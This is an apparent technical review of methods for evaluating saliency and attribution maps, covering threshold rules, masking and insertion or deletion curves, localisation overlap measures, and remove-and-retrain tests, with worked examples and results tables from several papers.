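The size problem appeared early in explanations of graph neural networks, because researchers usually turn edge scores into a smaller graph before evaluating them. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common evaluation for these explanation methods. *PowerGraph* (2024), which applied that evaluation to power grids, lists GraphFramEx's three rules for reducing an explanation. Sparsity drops a fixed share of the edges, threshold keeps edges above a fixed score, and top-k keeps a fixed number of edges. Top-k and sparsity are equivalent for graphs of the same size but not for graphs of different sizes, since ten edges are half of a graph with 20 edges and 0.5% of a graph with 2,000.

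In the six-region example, the rule can determine which method wins. Suppose a second map underrates B but scores every region except F highly, giving A 0.90, D 0.85, C 0.80, E 0.75, B 0.70 and F 0.10. The table gives the model's output on each kept set.

| Rule | Correct map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.50 | A: 0.50 | A, B, C, D, E: 1.00 |
| Top two | A, B: 0.80 | A, D: 0.55 |
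| Top half | A, B, C: 0.90 | A, C, D: 0.65 |

The score threshold favours the second map only because that map keeps five regions instead of one. With equal sizes, the correct map wins.

*Zorro* (2021) documents this problem on real graphs, comparing its own method, which selects a hard set directly, with methods whose scores needed a cut. One of the three cutting rules rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and kept those above 0.01. All three rules produced dense explanations, but under the 0.01 rule their size varied more and depended on the distribution of the scores. The paper warns that the choice of rule can bias an evaluation and that explanations of different sizes are hard to compare.

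Amara and colleagues found that no method was best on every dimension of their evaluation. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a later framework for graphs, proposes comparing all methods on a dataset at the same fraction of removed edges, set by the smallest of the methods' critical thresholds. At that fraction, it found gradient-based methods and occlusion uninformative.

### F-Fidelity

Masked inputs can be unrealistic even when the sizes match. A test that keeps the top 5% of pixels hides the other 95%, and the network may not have been trained on such images. *F-Fidelity* reports that randomly hiding just 5% of an image's pixels lowered a ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73% to 57%, and hiding 10% lowered it to 42%. A steep deletion curve can therefore mean that the model performs poorly when pixels are missing, whichever ones they are.

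The proposed test works as follows:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with up to a share β of their elements randomly hidden. The default is 10%.
2. Rank the elements of each test input and take the top s.
3. Hide a random half of these, but never more than a share β of the whole input.
4. Repeat the draw 50 times and average the copy's accuracy.
5. Subtract this from the copy's accuracy on complete inputs. The result, FFid+, should be high.
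6. Do the same with the elements outside the top s. The result, FFid−, should be low.

After fine-tuning on randomly masked images, the copy of the ResNet reached 73% accuracy with or without 10% of the pixels hidden. Because the masks are random, the model can't learn the class from their shape, as it could in tests that retrain a model on inputs masked according to a saliency map.

To test the measures, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to a saliency map and checked whether each measure ranked the versions correctly. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. The results are for CIFAR-100, with the important pixels hidden first and all sizes from 5% to 95% combined. R-Fidelity hides random portions without fine-tuning, and ROAR retrains the model.

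| Map degraded with noise | Plain masking | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Plain masking ranked noisier Grad-CAM maps above cleaner ones. F-Fidelity did much better, but its score was still weak, at 0.26, for LayerCAM, which also builds its maps from a network's internal grids. When the tests hid the unimportant pixels first, all four tests recovered the correct order for all three types of map. On text, plain masking mostly did about as well as F-Fidelity. A sentiment model lost less than three points of accuracy when 10% of the words in its input were hidden, so there was little need to fine-tune it.

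The test is also less faithful to the original model, because it scores the map against the fine-tuned copy. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, accuracy on complete images fell from 50.3% to 46.9%, so the copy's predictions must differ from the original's on at least 3% of the images. Larger values of β made the copies more robust but reduced their agreement with the original. Grad-CAM maps of both models looked similar to the researchers, but a visual comparison cannot show that the models rely on the same pixels.

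The more surprising claim is that the test can recover how many elements matter. For example, an image might have 1,000 pixels, of which only 200 matter, all equally, and a map might rank those 200 first. The table gives the average number of important pixels the test hides for each size s.

| Top pixels considered (s) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 150 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
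| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 33 | 67 | 100 |
| 400 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

The number of hidden pixels rises with s until it reaches the test's limit of β × 1,000. While s is below 200, every hidden pixel is important. Above 200, the draw also includes unimportant pixels. With β = 0.15, the limit takes effect only at s = 300. Between 200 and 300, the test hides more pixels but a smaller share of them is important. These two effects cancel exactly, so the result stays flat. With β = 0.05, the result is flat from 100 to 200. The flat range always has one end at 200, the true number of important pixels, while the other end depends on β.

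The theorem assumes that the elements fall into tiers of equal influence and that the map ranks them by their Shapley values. The researchers tested it on coloured handwritten digits that filled 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the image. The curves changed direction near the expected sizes, though more gradually than in theory. This supports the mechanism in a favourable case. The theorem cannot be used to decide how many pixels to keep from a doubtful map, because it assumes a correct ranking and many real images have no sharp boundary between pixels that matter and pixels that don't. Even in the digit images, the network may use only part of the digit to recognise it.

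### What replaces the hidden parts

Poolpol and colleagues tested different patch replacements on their breast-scan transformer, using 116 test scans. They replaced patches with a value darker than any in the test scans, with a brighter one, or with the darkest value in the same scan. A fourth option, attention masking, excludes a patch from the transformer's attention calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some methods, and lower values are better.

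| Method | Black | Darkest in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score within about 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best two methods beat the random order by 0.176. A researcher who used only black patches might conclude that none of the maps was informative.

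The paper also concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement, but these figures support that less well. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two in every column, and where they swap places, their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The weaker methods are also close together. For one of them, GMAR, the paper gives two different areas with attention masking, 0.412 and 0.445, and whether it ranks above or below HiResCAM depends on which is right.

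The researchers also measured the area for only the first 30% of the deletion steps, which is closer to how a thresholded map would be used. Gradient Attention Rollout scored slightly better here, at 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM, but these intervals overlap too.

Combining classes made a larger difference. Plain attention gives one map for all classes, whereas Grad-CAM explains a particular class. To compare them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three diagnoses and used absolute gradients instead of discarding negative ones. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512, while attention from the last layer scored 0.407. This suggests that much of Grad-CAM's lead came from explaining a particular class, but the experiment does not isolate that effect because the treatment of signs changed at the same time.

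### A measure that uses magnitudes

Some changes that a viewer would notice at once don't affect curves based on rank. In *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) added up to 10% of the maximum to every score in a map. The background brightened, but the existing insertion and deletion scores stayed the same, as expected from the invariance proof.

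Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, compares two curves during insertion. The first, mₖ, is the model's output after restoring the top k parts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and adjusted so that it never falls. The second, dₖ, is those parts' share of the map's total absolute score. Before a final rescaling, the insertion score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(m_k - |m_k - d_k|\big).$$

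The penalty |mₖ − dₖ| is zero when the map's scores accumulate at the same rate as the model's output. The deletion test, where a low score is good, adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

The table shows the formula's results for the six regions with F's score set to zero, and then for three altered versions. At each step it lists the highest output so far, so the curve doesn't fall when F returns. Regions tied after the cut keep their original order.

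| Version of the map | Area from rank alone | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F set to zero | 0.858 | 0 | 0.858 |
| 0.10 added to every score | 0.858 | 0.103 | 0.755 |
| Squared | 0.858 | 0.082 | 0.777 |
| Cut to A and B | 0.858 | 0.079 | 0.779 |

The measure detects all three alterations, including the cut, which leaves too little score on C, D and E. It does not detect the missing negative score for F, because the adjustment removes the drop that F causes. Doubling the map also has no effect, because dₖ uses shares of the total.

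On real images, the measure changed which map scored higher. For a picture of a warplane, a variant of Integrated Gradients had a larger insertion area than Guided Backpropagation (0.992 against 0.975). It also had a larger penalty for scattered background scores (0.183 against 0.067), and subtracting the penalties gave it the lower final score (0.809 against 0.908). Walker and colleagues treat this reversal as a correction. But Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so a cleaner background is weak evidence that a map explains the model better.

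The shape of the output curve can also favour sparse maps. If a classifier becomes almost certain once the top 5% of pixels are visible, a map's penalty is low when nearly all its attribution is on those pixels. Cutting the rest of the map then raises its test score, even if the classifier could have recognised the object from the other 95% of pixels.

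## Matching a thresholded map to human-marked regions

Localisation tests compare a saliency map with a region that people have marked, such as the outline of a bird or a tumour. Unlike masking tests, they don't run the model again. Most need a set of kept pixels instead of scores, so the result depends on the threshold as well as on the map.

### Overlap, peak and mass

The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the kept set K shares with the marked region M, divided by the area that the two cover together:

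$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|K \cap M|}{|K \cup M|}.$$

Suppose a strip of ten pixels has saliency scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a person has marked the first five. After thresholding, precision is the fraction of kept pixels that are marked, and recall is the fraction of marked pixels that are kept.

| Threshold | Pixels kept | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
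| 0.70 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| None | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The map ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one, yet its IoU varies from 0.40 to 1.00 depending on the threshold. Keeping the whole strip gives 0.50. Many localisation studies count an image as correct when the IoU is at least 0.5, so a box around the entire picture passes if the object fills at least half of it.

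The pointing game needs no threshold because it measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the marked region. The strip passes whether or not the map is thresholded. A map with its peak on the object and all its other scores on the background would also pass.

Relevance mass accuracy is the marked region's share of the total score:

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in M}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

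For the strip this is 3.2 out of 4.0, or 0.80. The formula contains no threshold, but thresholding the map first still changes the result. A threshold of 0.15 raises it to 0.86, and the three higher thresholds all raise it to 1.00, including the one that discards three of the five marked pixels. Squaring the scores raises it to 0.93. The measure doesn't penalize missing part of the region, so a strict threshold helps any map whose highest scores are inside the region.

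### Weakly supervised localisation

Thresholds have mattered most in weakly supervised object localisation, where researchers draw boxes from a classifier's maps. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. CAM applies to networks that compute each class score by averaging each final grid over the whole image and then taking a weighted sum of the averages. It takes the same weighted sum at each cell of the grids instead, which gives a map whose mean is the class score.

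CAM draws a box around the part of the map above 20% of its maximum value, and Grad-CAM does the same with a 15% threshold. Because these maps often cover only an object's most distinctive part, later methods tried to make them cover more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. Reported localization accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a set of bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

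*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), the extended version of an earlier paper, lists how each localization method set its threshold. CutMix used 0.15, SPG's designers searched a grid of values, and the ADL paper did not discuss the threshold. The CutMix paper divides each map by its maximum, while its code also shifts the lowest score to 0. At a threshold of 0.15, the strip has an IoU of 0.71 with the paper's rule and 0.83 with the code's.

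To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues divided each dataset into training images with class labels only, a small held-out set with marked objects, and a test set. The held-out set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. They trained each method with 30 random combinations of settings and chose the combination that performed best on the held-out set. They also scored only the map for the true class, because the earlier accuracy figures had counted an image as wrong whenever the classifier named the wrong object.

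Each method then got the threshold that suited it best. If box(s, τ) is the tightest box around the largest connected piece that survives a cut at τ, and B is the marked box, their measure is

$$\text{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta) = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{IoU}(\text{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\, B^{(n)}) \ge \delta\big],$$

with δ set to 0.5. A later version averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers all the boxes, not just the largest. For images with marked outlines, they used pixel average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. The strip alone would score 1.00.

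Under this protocol, none of the five methods published after CAM improved on it substantially, and CAM ranked first on ImageNet. A simple baseline that trained on ten marked images per class, instead of using them to choose settings, beat them all. The conference paper called the earlier progress "illusory", while the extended version says only that the reported gains "may be an overestimation". The milder wording fits the evidence better. The protocol changed the threshold, the tuning and the treatment of classification errors together, so the comparison does not show how much of the apparent progress came from thresholds.

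Later researchers adopted the measures but disagreed about the threshold. MaxBoxAcc uses the threshold that gives the best score on the images being evaluated, yet *MinMaxCAM* (2021) describes it as threshold-free. *Weakly Supervised Object Localization via Transformer with Implicit Spatial Calibration* (2022) objects that choosing a threshold from the test set's marked boxes breaks the rules of weak supervision. It adds an evaluation on a separate set of bird images, but computing MaxBoxAcc on those images would still mean choosing the threshold that suits them best.

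*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* tested thresholds chosen on validation images instead of test images. With validation boxes drawn by people, CAM's score fell only slightly, from 70.4% to 69.5% on CUB and from 64.1% to 63.9% on ImageNet. With boxes from selective search, an automatic method for proposing object regions, CAM scored only 28.0% on CUB, compared with 69.9% when the threshold came from the test set. Even with equal thresholds, HaS, which hides random patches during training, beat CAM on CUB by 75.9% to 70.4%, but it scored slightly lower on ImageNet.

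Normalisation still matters when the best threshold is used, because MaxBoxAcc applies one threshold to all images. Suppose a second strip, again with the first five pixels marked, has one score of 0.9, four of 0.8 and five of 0.6. If both strips are divided by their maximum, no single threshold selects exactly the marked pixels in both, and the best average IoU is 0.75. If each strip is instead rescaled so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1, a threshold of 0.3 does.

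*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) correctly points out that its gains under these measures cannot come from the choice of threshold, but a change in normalisation can have some of the same effect. The paper chose the percentile for its normalisation on the held-out set. Bae et al. (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proposed setting thresholds relative to a percentile, which limits the effect of outliers. They reported the best results to date on three datasets, but they also made two other changes to CAM.

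### Agreement with people or with the model

Localisation tests have also been used in medical imaging, where Saporta and colleagues applied them in 2022 to evaluate saliency maps of chest X-rays. People in this field strongly want to check models against expert judgement, but a classifier can reach the right diagnosis for reasons an expert would not accept.

*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 workshop paper by Somani and Prasad, objects that attribution maps are meant to reflect the basis of a classifier's decision, not to cover whole objects. If a network recognises a bird from its beak alone, or from the foliage around it, a faithful map will overlap poorly with the bird's outline. Spreading the scores over the whole bird would raise the IoU but make the map less faithful.

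The analysis by Choe and colleagues shows why no threshold can solve this. Their example is a classifier that recognises ducks and scores each patch by the probability that the picture contains a duck, given what the patch shows. A cut can keep the duck's feet and remove the water only if the feet score higher, which means that this ratio must exceed 1:

$$\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{water})}{p(\text{feet})}.$$

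For example, suppose half of all pictures contain ducks. Water fills 50% of the patches in duck pictures and 10% in the others, while feet fill 5% and 2%. A water patch then has a 0.83 probability of coming from a duck picture, and a patch showing feet has a 0.71 probability. Any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water, even though all the scores are correct. If water filled 40% of the patches in the other pictures, its probability would fall to 0.56, and a threshold could keep the feet and remove the water. The overlap would improve because the training data had changed what the classifier relies on.

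Somani and Prasad compared saliency maps for a ResNet-50 with outlines of birds. The average IoU ranged from 0.31 for KernelSHAP to 0.72 for Grad-CAM++. These figures are hard to interpret because the threshold can change the IoU a lot, and they describe their thresholds only as "suitable". For Grad-CAM on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of everyday objects, they report an IoU of 0.70 but say the map covers only 50–60% of the object. IoU can't exceed coverage for the same kept region and outline, because it divides the same overlap by an area at least as large. The two figures must come from different thresholds or outlines, and the coverage figure did use outlines from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model.

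Somani and Prasad also used SAM2 to improve the overlap. They combined the maps from several methods, marked high-scoring pixels as foreground and the lowest-scoring 10% as background, and had SAM2 draw the outline. The resulting IoU on Pascal VOC was 78.4%, close to the 79.4% of a network trained on complete outlines. They attribute this gain to SAM2 rather than to the maps. SAM2 has no access to the classifier, so the better outline isn't evidence of a better explanation.

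Measures of overlap and faithfulness can rank the same maps in opposite ways. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) evaluates maps on eight datasets with marked regions. For three of the datasets, the reference is the object's foreground, as a proxy for what people would mark. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs as showing a man or a woman. People marked the regions in these photographs. Higher is better in every column.

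| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Input times gradient | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.68 |

Integrated Gradients has the highest IoU by a small margin but the lowest score on the other two measures. Grad-CAM ranks second on those two and near the bottom on IoU. The insertion test is also flawed, and it probably favours RISE, which likewise builds its maps from partly masked images. Still, a researcher who looked only at IoU would choose Integrated Gradients, which scored lowest on insertion, the only test that involved the model.

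### Brain scans with a known signal

One reply to this objection is to design a task in which only a known part of the input contains the information needed to predict the answer. If the model predicts well, it must have used that part, and a map that misses it misrepresents the model. Schwenke and Atzmueller's ANDOR datasets do this with short rows of values. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* does it with about 45,000 unaltered brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

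The researchers started with measurements of single brain regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. A network could predict the raw volume from other regions, because head size and ageing affect the whole brain. They therefore extracted the main patterns of variation shared by the other regions' measurements, predicted the caudate's volume from these patterns by regression, and used the part that the regression could not explain as the new prediction target.

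To check that the signal was local, they blanked out each region and trained new networks on the altered scans. For the caudate, R² fell from 0.88 to 0.03, and for the intensity of the pallidum, another deep structure, it fell from 0.74 to 0.00. With the brain stem blanked out, however, a network still reached an R² of 0.31.

They also tested less localised targets. Two "artificial diseases" each depended on an unusual combination of values in two regions. Another task was to predict the volume of white-matter lesions, which vary in position from person to person. The last task, predicting a person's age, had no known region, so they compared the maps with 17 markers of ageing from earlier studies.

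They put every map of a brain scan through the steps described earlier, from absolute values to a percentile cut. According to their companion paper, the smoothing step reduced the test's penalty for scores just outside the correct region, and they also widened the regions of the single-region targets by 2 mm because boundary voxels carry information about size and shape.

Besides relevance mass, they used two measures for single regions. A map counted as a hit if the correct region was among the top three when regions were ranked by the 99th percentile of the scores inside them. It counted as a false alarm if any score more than 2 cm from the correct region exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm of it. The LRP column gives the range over four variants.

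| Target | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad | False alarms, LRP | False alarms, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum intensity | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen intensity | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
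| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
| Orbital gyrus area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM often missed the correct region, and LRP often highlighted distant ones. Taking Grad-CAM's map from an earlier, finer layer raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65 but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08.

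No threshold made either method perform well. The researchers tried five thresholds, from the 0th to the 99th percentile, and adopted the 99th, which gave the best scores in nearly every case, though relevance mass favours strict thresholds anyway. Using each method's best threshold for each task instead hardly changed the scores and left the ranking of the methods the same. A threshold removes the lowest values in a map, so it can't help when the highest values are in the wrong place. The pattern was the same for a second type of network, a DenseNet-121.

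The order reversed on 7,769 ImageNet photographs, where LRP and Grad-CAM scored well and SmoothGrad scored less well. The researchers conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM suit natural images and fail on brain scans. But the post-processing and the reference changed along with the type of image. For photographs, the researchers summed the colour channels and discarded negative scores, which can remove important pixels from a gradient map such as SmoothGrad's. They also used the object's outline as the reference without checking that the network had relied on the whole object. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the post-processing or from the difference between a planted signal and a human outline.

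Even with a planted signal, a faithful map can score poorly, as the study acknowledges in its supplement. Suppose region 1 shows the target plus a general effect of ageing, region 2 shows only the ageing effect, and the two effects are independent and equally variable. Region 2 alone predicts nothing, and region 1 alone gives an R² of 0.5. Subtracting region 2 from region 1 gives an R² of 1, so the best model uses both equally. Its gradient map is faithful but has a relevance mass of only 0.50, because half of its score falls in region 2, which is counted as wrong. Blanking region 1 would still reduce R² to zero, so the researchers' check would not reveal the problem.

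Regions like region 2 are called suppressor variables. The supplement argues that maps for biomedical use should give priority to regions directly related to the target. This preference is reasonable for doctors, but it brings back a human judgement about what a map should show. The preference also conflicts with the main paper's claim that scores outside the target region can confidently be treated as errors of the method. LRP's false alarms are therefore weaker evidence of error than Grad-CAM's misses. The networks could not predict the putamen's intensity without the putamen, yet it was never among the top three regions in Grad-CAM's standard maps.

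## Retraining a model on the inputs that survive the cut

Localisation tests leave the model out, and masking tests run it on inputs with gaps, unlike those in its training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by training a new model on the altered inputs:

1. Compute a saliency map for every input in the training set and the test set.
2. Cut every map at the same share of the input, such as the top 10%.
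3. Remove either the parts above the cut or the parts below it, and fill the gaps with a replacement value.
4. Train a new model on the altered training set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set.

If the researchers removed the highest-scoring parts, low accuracy counts in the map's favour. If they kept only those parts, high accuracy does.

Retraining can be used to test a saliency map or to build a surrogate. The test compares the accuracy of models retrained after different attribution methods, or random removal, have decided which inputs to cut. A surrogate stands in for the original model and needs only part of each input, so it should be judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two models make the same prediction. Accuracy does not determine fidelity. Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a + b − 1 of the inputs, so two models that are each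 right in 85% of cases may agree on anywhere from 70% to 100% of them.

### ROAR and SmoothGrad-squared

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced this test, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from photographs, retrained the network, and found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad performed poorly, but SmoothGrad-squared, which squares the map from each noisy copy of the image before averaging, was one of the best.

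The ROAR result does not show whether the gain came from removing the signs or from raising the scores of pixels whose gradients vary from copy to copy.

ROAR's results also depend on how much the inputs duplicate one another. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, the label equals that value, and the original model uses only the first input. A faithful map gives the first input the whole score. Removing that input leaves the second, so the new model still reaches 100% accuracy and the map appears to have failed. Keeping only the top-scoring input can make an unfaithful map appear to succeed, because a map that selects the second input also leads to 100% accuracy. In both cases, accuracy measures whether the remaining inputs contain enough information to predict the label, not which input the original model used.

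### Negative scores that stay in the image

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traced part of ROAR's poor results to signed scores. ROAR removes pixels from the highest score down, so after a 90% cut the new model trains on the tenth of the image with the most negative scores. Those pixels can still be informative. In a photograph of a wolf, fur may have a negative score because it is even stronger evidence for "husky", but a new model can still use it to tell wolves from birds.

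A part of the image can even support a class and still get a negative score. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then turn these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Suppose a class has probability p before a feature is present. The feature multiplies the exponentiated score of that class by a, and those of the other classes by b on average, weighted by their probabilities. The new probability is

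$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b},$$

which is lower than p whenever a is less than b. For example, if three classes start at one third each and a feature adds 1, 2 and 0 to their raw scores, the first class falls from 33% to 24%. The feature has a positive attribution for the raw score of that class and a negative one for its probability.

As remedies, Cai and colleagues suggest ranking the parts by absolute score before removing them, or keeping the highest-scoring parts and removing the rest, which they call KEAR ("keep and retrain"). In an example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the features removed, KEAR led to accuracy more than 20% higher than ROAR did. Removing features by absolute score lowered accuracy to 6% below that of random removal, as expected if the map finds relevant features.

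The researchers then compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. Under ROAR, all three did worse than random removal, and Integrated Gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top-scoring parts instead of removing them, Integrated Gradients always ranked first.

Full retraining takes a lot of computation because it requires maps for the whole training set and many rounds of training. A faster version, KAFT-C, starts from the original model and adjusts only its final classification layer. With 10% of the training data and a tenth of the usual training rounds, it is about 100 times as fast as KEAR. It also stays closer to the original model because the earlier layers do not change.

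The researchers ran this version by keeping the parts with the highest scores and, separately, by removing those with the highest absolute scores, with cuts from 10% to 90%. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves, where higher is better. Expected Gradients averages over several baselines, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise to the points along the path from the baseline.

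| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 26.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 | 2.8 | −5.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 39.5 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Gradient times input | – | – | – | 13.0 | 2.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.5 | 20.0 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 3.3 |
| Expected Gradients | – | – | – | 20.7 | 15.6 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | – | – | – | 30.1 | 30.1 |

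The researchers treat the strong results for Integrated Gradients as support for the new tests because theory led them to expect it to win. This makes the argument partly circular. They blamed the test when ROAR contradicted the theory, but blamed the method when Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random on the Swin transformer. They do identify a specific fault in ROAR and offer two possible reasons for the failure on Swin. The output may level off along much of the path from the baseline, or effects can cancel, as in f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)². For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both variables a score of 0, although removing either one alone would change the output from 0 to 1.

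The test may also favour Integrated Gradients because it fills in the removed inputs with the same baseline that the method uses. The researchers chose this baseline because they argue that the method's scores only have meaning relative to it. But on MNIST, a black baseline gives black background pixels a score of 0 for any network, so keeping the highest-scoring pixels mostly keeps parts of the digit. Some of the method's large lead on MNIST may therefore come from the image rather than the model.

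### When the mask reveals the label

A new model can also learn from which parts of the input were removed. Suppose each input has four cells, each 0 or 1. The label equals the value of the fourth cell, and the other three values are set by coin flips. A useless attribution method gives its highest score to the first cell whenever the model predicts 0 and to the second whenever it predicts 1. The cut keeps only the highest-scoring cell, and dots mark the removed cells.

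| Original input | Label | Input after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 1 0 | 0 | 0 · · · |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 · · · |
| 0 1 0 1 | 1 | · 1 · · |
| 1 0 1 1 | 1 | · 0 · · |

The cut discards the fourth cell, the only one that determined the label, and keeps one cell whose value was set by a coin flip. The position of the kept cell reveals the label, so the new model can still be right every time. It would do equally well if every kept value were replaced with the same constant.

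The leak depends on how the researcher fills the gaps. If zeros replace the dots, a kept 1 still shows its position, but a kept 0 leaves a row of four zeros. The new model is then right in the half of cases where a 1 is kept and has to guess in the other half, for an accuracy of 75%. If coin flips fill the gaps, nothing marks the kept cell and accuracy falls to 50%.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) criticises retraining tests because the removed pixels in a photograph can trace an object's outline, so a network can learn the class from the shape of the gap. The paper's alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each gap with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. ROAD then tests the original model without retraining, which assumes that the filled images are realistic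 enough for that model.

KEAR deals with the problem of negative scores by keeping the top-scoring parts, but it gives better ratings to maps whose masks reveal the class, because this leakage raises the new model's accuracy. In ROAR, which removes those parts, the same leakage lowers a map's rating.

One check could be to train another model on the blank masks alone. High accuracy would show that the masks contain information about the class, but not that the map is wrong. For an AND gate with two inputs, for example, a faithful map must keep both inputs when the output is true, but may keep only one false input when the output is false. The number of removed inputs then reveals the class even though the map is correct.

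### Leakage on the ANDOR datasets

Leakage can be measured on the ANDOR datasets because their rules are known. Schwenke and Atzmueller masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input in the same sample, then retrained the model. They compared its accuracy with a "logical accuracy" based only on what the surviving values imply. For example, if one input of an AND gate is true and the other is masked, the gate's output is unknown.

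Sometimes the new model kept its accuracy of 100% even though the surviving values did not determine all the labels. But a model can also gain accuracy by guessing. With two classes, a random guess is right half the time, and some guesses are better than random. For example, an AND gate with two masked inputs is false in three of the four cases. The researchers therefore calculated a second logical accuracy that takes these probabilities into account.

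The table gives the gap between the new model's accuracy and each logical accuracy, averaged over the 21 datasets. The last column comes from a more direct test for leakage, which checks for samples that have identical relevant inputs after masking but that the new model puts in different classes. Only the irrelevant inputs can cause this difference, so the test used lower thresholds that let some of them survive.

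| Method | Gap to strict logic (points) | Gap to informed guessing (points) | Conflicting classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 22.3 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| LRP-Rollout | 27.0 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Attention | 28.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| LRP-Full | 32.4 | 10.8 | 31.1 |
| Deconvolution | 34.0 | 16.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepLift | 36.0 | 16.9 | 11.0 |
| LRP-Transformer | 36.6 | 14.4 | 23.7 |
| SHAP-IQ | 37.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
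| KernelSHAP | 38.7 | 16.7 | 6.4 |
| Feature permutation | 40.4 | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 41.2 | 14.8 | 23.5 |
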